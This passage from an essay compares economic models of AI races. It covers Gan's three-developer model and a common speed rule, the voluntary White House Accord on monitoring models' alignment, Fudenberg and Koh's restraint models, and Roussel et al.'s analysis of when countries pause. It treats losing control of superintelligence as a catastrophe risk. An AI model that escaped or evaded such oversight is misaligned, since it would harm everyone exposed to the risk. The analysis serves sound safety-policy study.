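| All three, to 0.06% research | 69 months | 33% | 6% | 330 | 330 |

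A developer that almost stops its research loses about a fifth of its value, while each rival's value roughly doubles. The rivals gain from the lower risk and from having one fewer competitor. They also slow down somewhat, reaching the technology after about 20 months, so the public waits only about two months longer. The risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule for all three developers.

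A developer that holds back more moderately loses surprisingly little. Cutting research to 5 percent halves its chance of the prize, but raises everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 35 percent, which almost makes up for the loss. The table also leaves out income earned along the way, which can be higher for a developer that does less research because it can serve more customers.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's worked example, assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of the competition to match. The model can predict how the outcome changes under different rules, but not how fast developers will go.

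### Why the developers race

Gan's common rule sets one research share for all three developers to maximise their combined value. That share is 0.06 percent, which almost stops research and lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months, so the rule is much closer to a pause than to what Amodei proposes. If the delay in arrival is capped at 12 months, the best share is 7.7 percent and the risk of catastrophe is 47 percent.

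Gan explains the gap between 18 and 69 months by asking how much safer the takeoff must become with another month of delay for a developer to accept that delay. The model adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Under the common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, which makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing developer needs a reduction of 0.083. It bears only a third of the danger its own research creates, which raises the requirement to 0.0075. The remaining 0.075 or so is needed because a developer that waits loses part of its chance of commercial leadership to its rivals.

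If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to its level under the common rule. But this share depends on which change is counted first. If developers already took full account of the danger they create, removing the contest would close only the last 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. The table compares Gan's main case with one in which the risk at full speed is 25 percent. The length of the slower takeoff and the gain in value follow from Gan's formulas.

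| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |
| Gain in each developer's value from a common rule | 230% | 19% |

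At a 25 percent risk, the contest no longer explains most of the gap, and developers have much less to gain from an agreement. Below about 12 percent, impatience and the danger that developers impose on one another would be enough to cause the race even without a prize. In surveys of AI researchers, the median risk estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the figure used in the model should be higher, because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff actually happens.

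All these results also depend on safety researchers learning steadily as time passes. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### One rule for all the developers in a country

If every American developer followed such a rule, users would bear most of the loss. In Gan's main case, they would get the most advanced AI 51 months later, which at a 3 percent discount rate reduces the present value of its benefits by about 12 percent. The rule maximises only the companies' value, so it leaves out the users' wait and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

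The United States has an industry-wide agreement, but it does not cover speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
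- an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee to oversee the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

Gan finds that the Accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much as before by hurrying. More safety work could speed the race up. If all three developers raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The takeoff period would then last about 16 months. The risk would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, but adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

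This response is probably exaggerated, because the model leaves out the payments from customers, who would be left with no computing power. Gan also doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that slowing AI development would first require the industry to agree on what to limit, such as capabilities or computing power, and how to check compliance. The government would then have to remove legal obstacles and bind any company that refused to join. One obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Leicht warns that the president might be able to use it to stop companies from coordinating.

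Leicht also thinks that if one major developer refused to join, the world would face almost as much risk as before. The risk falls further in Gan's model, which assumes that each of the three developers creates a third of the danger. If two followed the common rule and the third kept racing at 50 percent, the risk would be about 39 percent instead of 75. Leicht's view is more plausible if a single reckless company can cause a disaster even when the others are cautious.

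Other critics distrust the people proposing the rules. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. A common limit on speed would protect whoever is ahead from being overtaken, and Anthropic was ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it isn't evidence that a limit would fail to reduce the risk.

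Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's employees to end up applying for jobs there. If the company's funders paid them well instead, they could become like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron. Amodei does want governments to make evaluators compulsory, which answers part of this objection but doesn't settle who would pay them.

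### When rivals hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, developers choose their pace once and cannot respond if a rival breaks a promise, so a voluntary pledge fails. In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model companies that can watch each other and react, and find that restraint can sometimes hold.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops developing can't restart, but it keeps earning from the technology it already has.

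If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before the point where the added danger outweighs the profit from moving further ahead. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If the news arrives slowly, a firm that stops may leave its rival racing for a long time. Both firms may therefore race forever, which makes disaster certain.

Firms must also believe that their rival is willing to stop. If they think it probably isn't, they race until a disaster occurs. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can even make matters worse in this case, because each firm is tempted to wait until the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, the firms can again stop racing.

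*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, and a firm's maximum development speed is 1. AI is safe as long as the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. A firm's profit rises at rate a with its own capability and falls at rate b with its rival's.

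If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). Keeping pace can last only if the danger from racing, h, is at least that large:

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

But a firm whose rival will race whatever happens gives up more by slowing down, because it loses the whole benefit of its own progress. Racing can therefore also persist as long as

h ≤ (1 − g)a

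Suppose that a is 2, b is 1 and safety research advances at half the maximum speed. If h is below 0.5, the firms race. If h is between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last, and both firms prefer restraint. If h is above 1, racing forever is no longer worthwhile. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Fiercer competition also helps in one respect, because the two firms gain less by racing together when b is closer to a.

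A firm may also develop a model internally long before its rival finds out, and the longer this lasts, the larger the lead it can build before the rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress. The Accord's auditors might therefore make a slowdown easier, even though the Accord doesn't limit speed. However, companies do not have to publish what the auditors find.

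Both papers model only two firms. In Gan's model, two racing developers take about 28 months and four take about 15, so restraint among the half-dozen companies near the frontier may be harder than the two papers suggest.

### Rival countries

America's technical lead over China is probably less than a year, so a year-long American slowdown could erase it. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries can shape AI's rules and norms. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can restrain China in other ways, such as limiting exports of advanced chips.

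In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Nobody has measured how large that advantage would be.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when two countries would each choose to halt work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of superintelligence, both countries lose C. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A country that pauses can still win, without that risk.

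For evenly matched countries, a country prefers to pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ 3.33 × W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

and prefers to pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ 2.83 × W × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1

Here σ measures how unpredictable the race is. The table shows the results for three sets of assumptions.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Unpredictability (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
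|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. A country that believed losing control could mean extinction would surely put C above 8.9 and pause regardless of what its rival did, while one that considered losing control no worse than losing the race would have a C close to zero and would race.

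The result is less encouraging when one country is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries behaved alike. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump's wish to keep the lead over China is evidence against their claim. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

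The four models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about the prize and about what rivals can see.

| Model | What the winner gets | What rivals see | When restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | A commercial prize, more likely for whoever arrives earlier | Nothing they can react to later | When a rule binds every developer |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Higher profits for as long as it is ahead | Each other's decision to stop, at once or after a delay | When danger is high, news travels fast and firms trust each other |
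| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Higher profits for as long as it is ahead | Each other's progress, at once or after a delay | When danger is high enough and secrets do not last too long |
| Roussel and colleagues | Anything from no advantage to everything | Nothing, because both choose once | When losing control is bad enough compared with losing the race |

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit whose worked example supplied Gan's figures, has made the most ambitious proposal for an international slowdown. Its *AI 2040* describes how action by the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan relies on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries advance gradually and reveal everything except their models' internal parameters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan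 A* calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

At a 3 percent discount rate, delaying all of superintelligence's benefits by ten years would reduce their present value by about 26 percent. On that measure alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome from, say, 60 percent to more than 81 percent. The plan's main weakness is political. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy even to an audience that would probably not listen.

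China's first response to the American calls for pacing was hostile. Leicht and Singer report that its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this reaction partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy.

Some Chinese engineers distrust the American companies too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI and thinks everyone should have cheap access to it. He expects AI to take over his speciality within a year, but he keeps working because other companies would build the same models even if he slowed down.

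Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Even then, each country would need a way to verify that the other had slowed down, and verification methods are still at an early stage.
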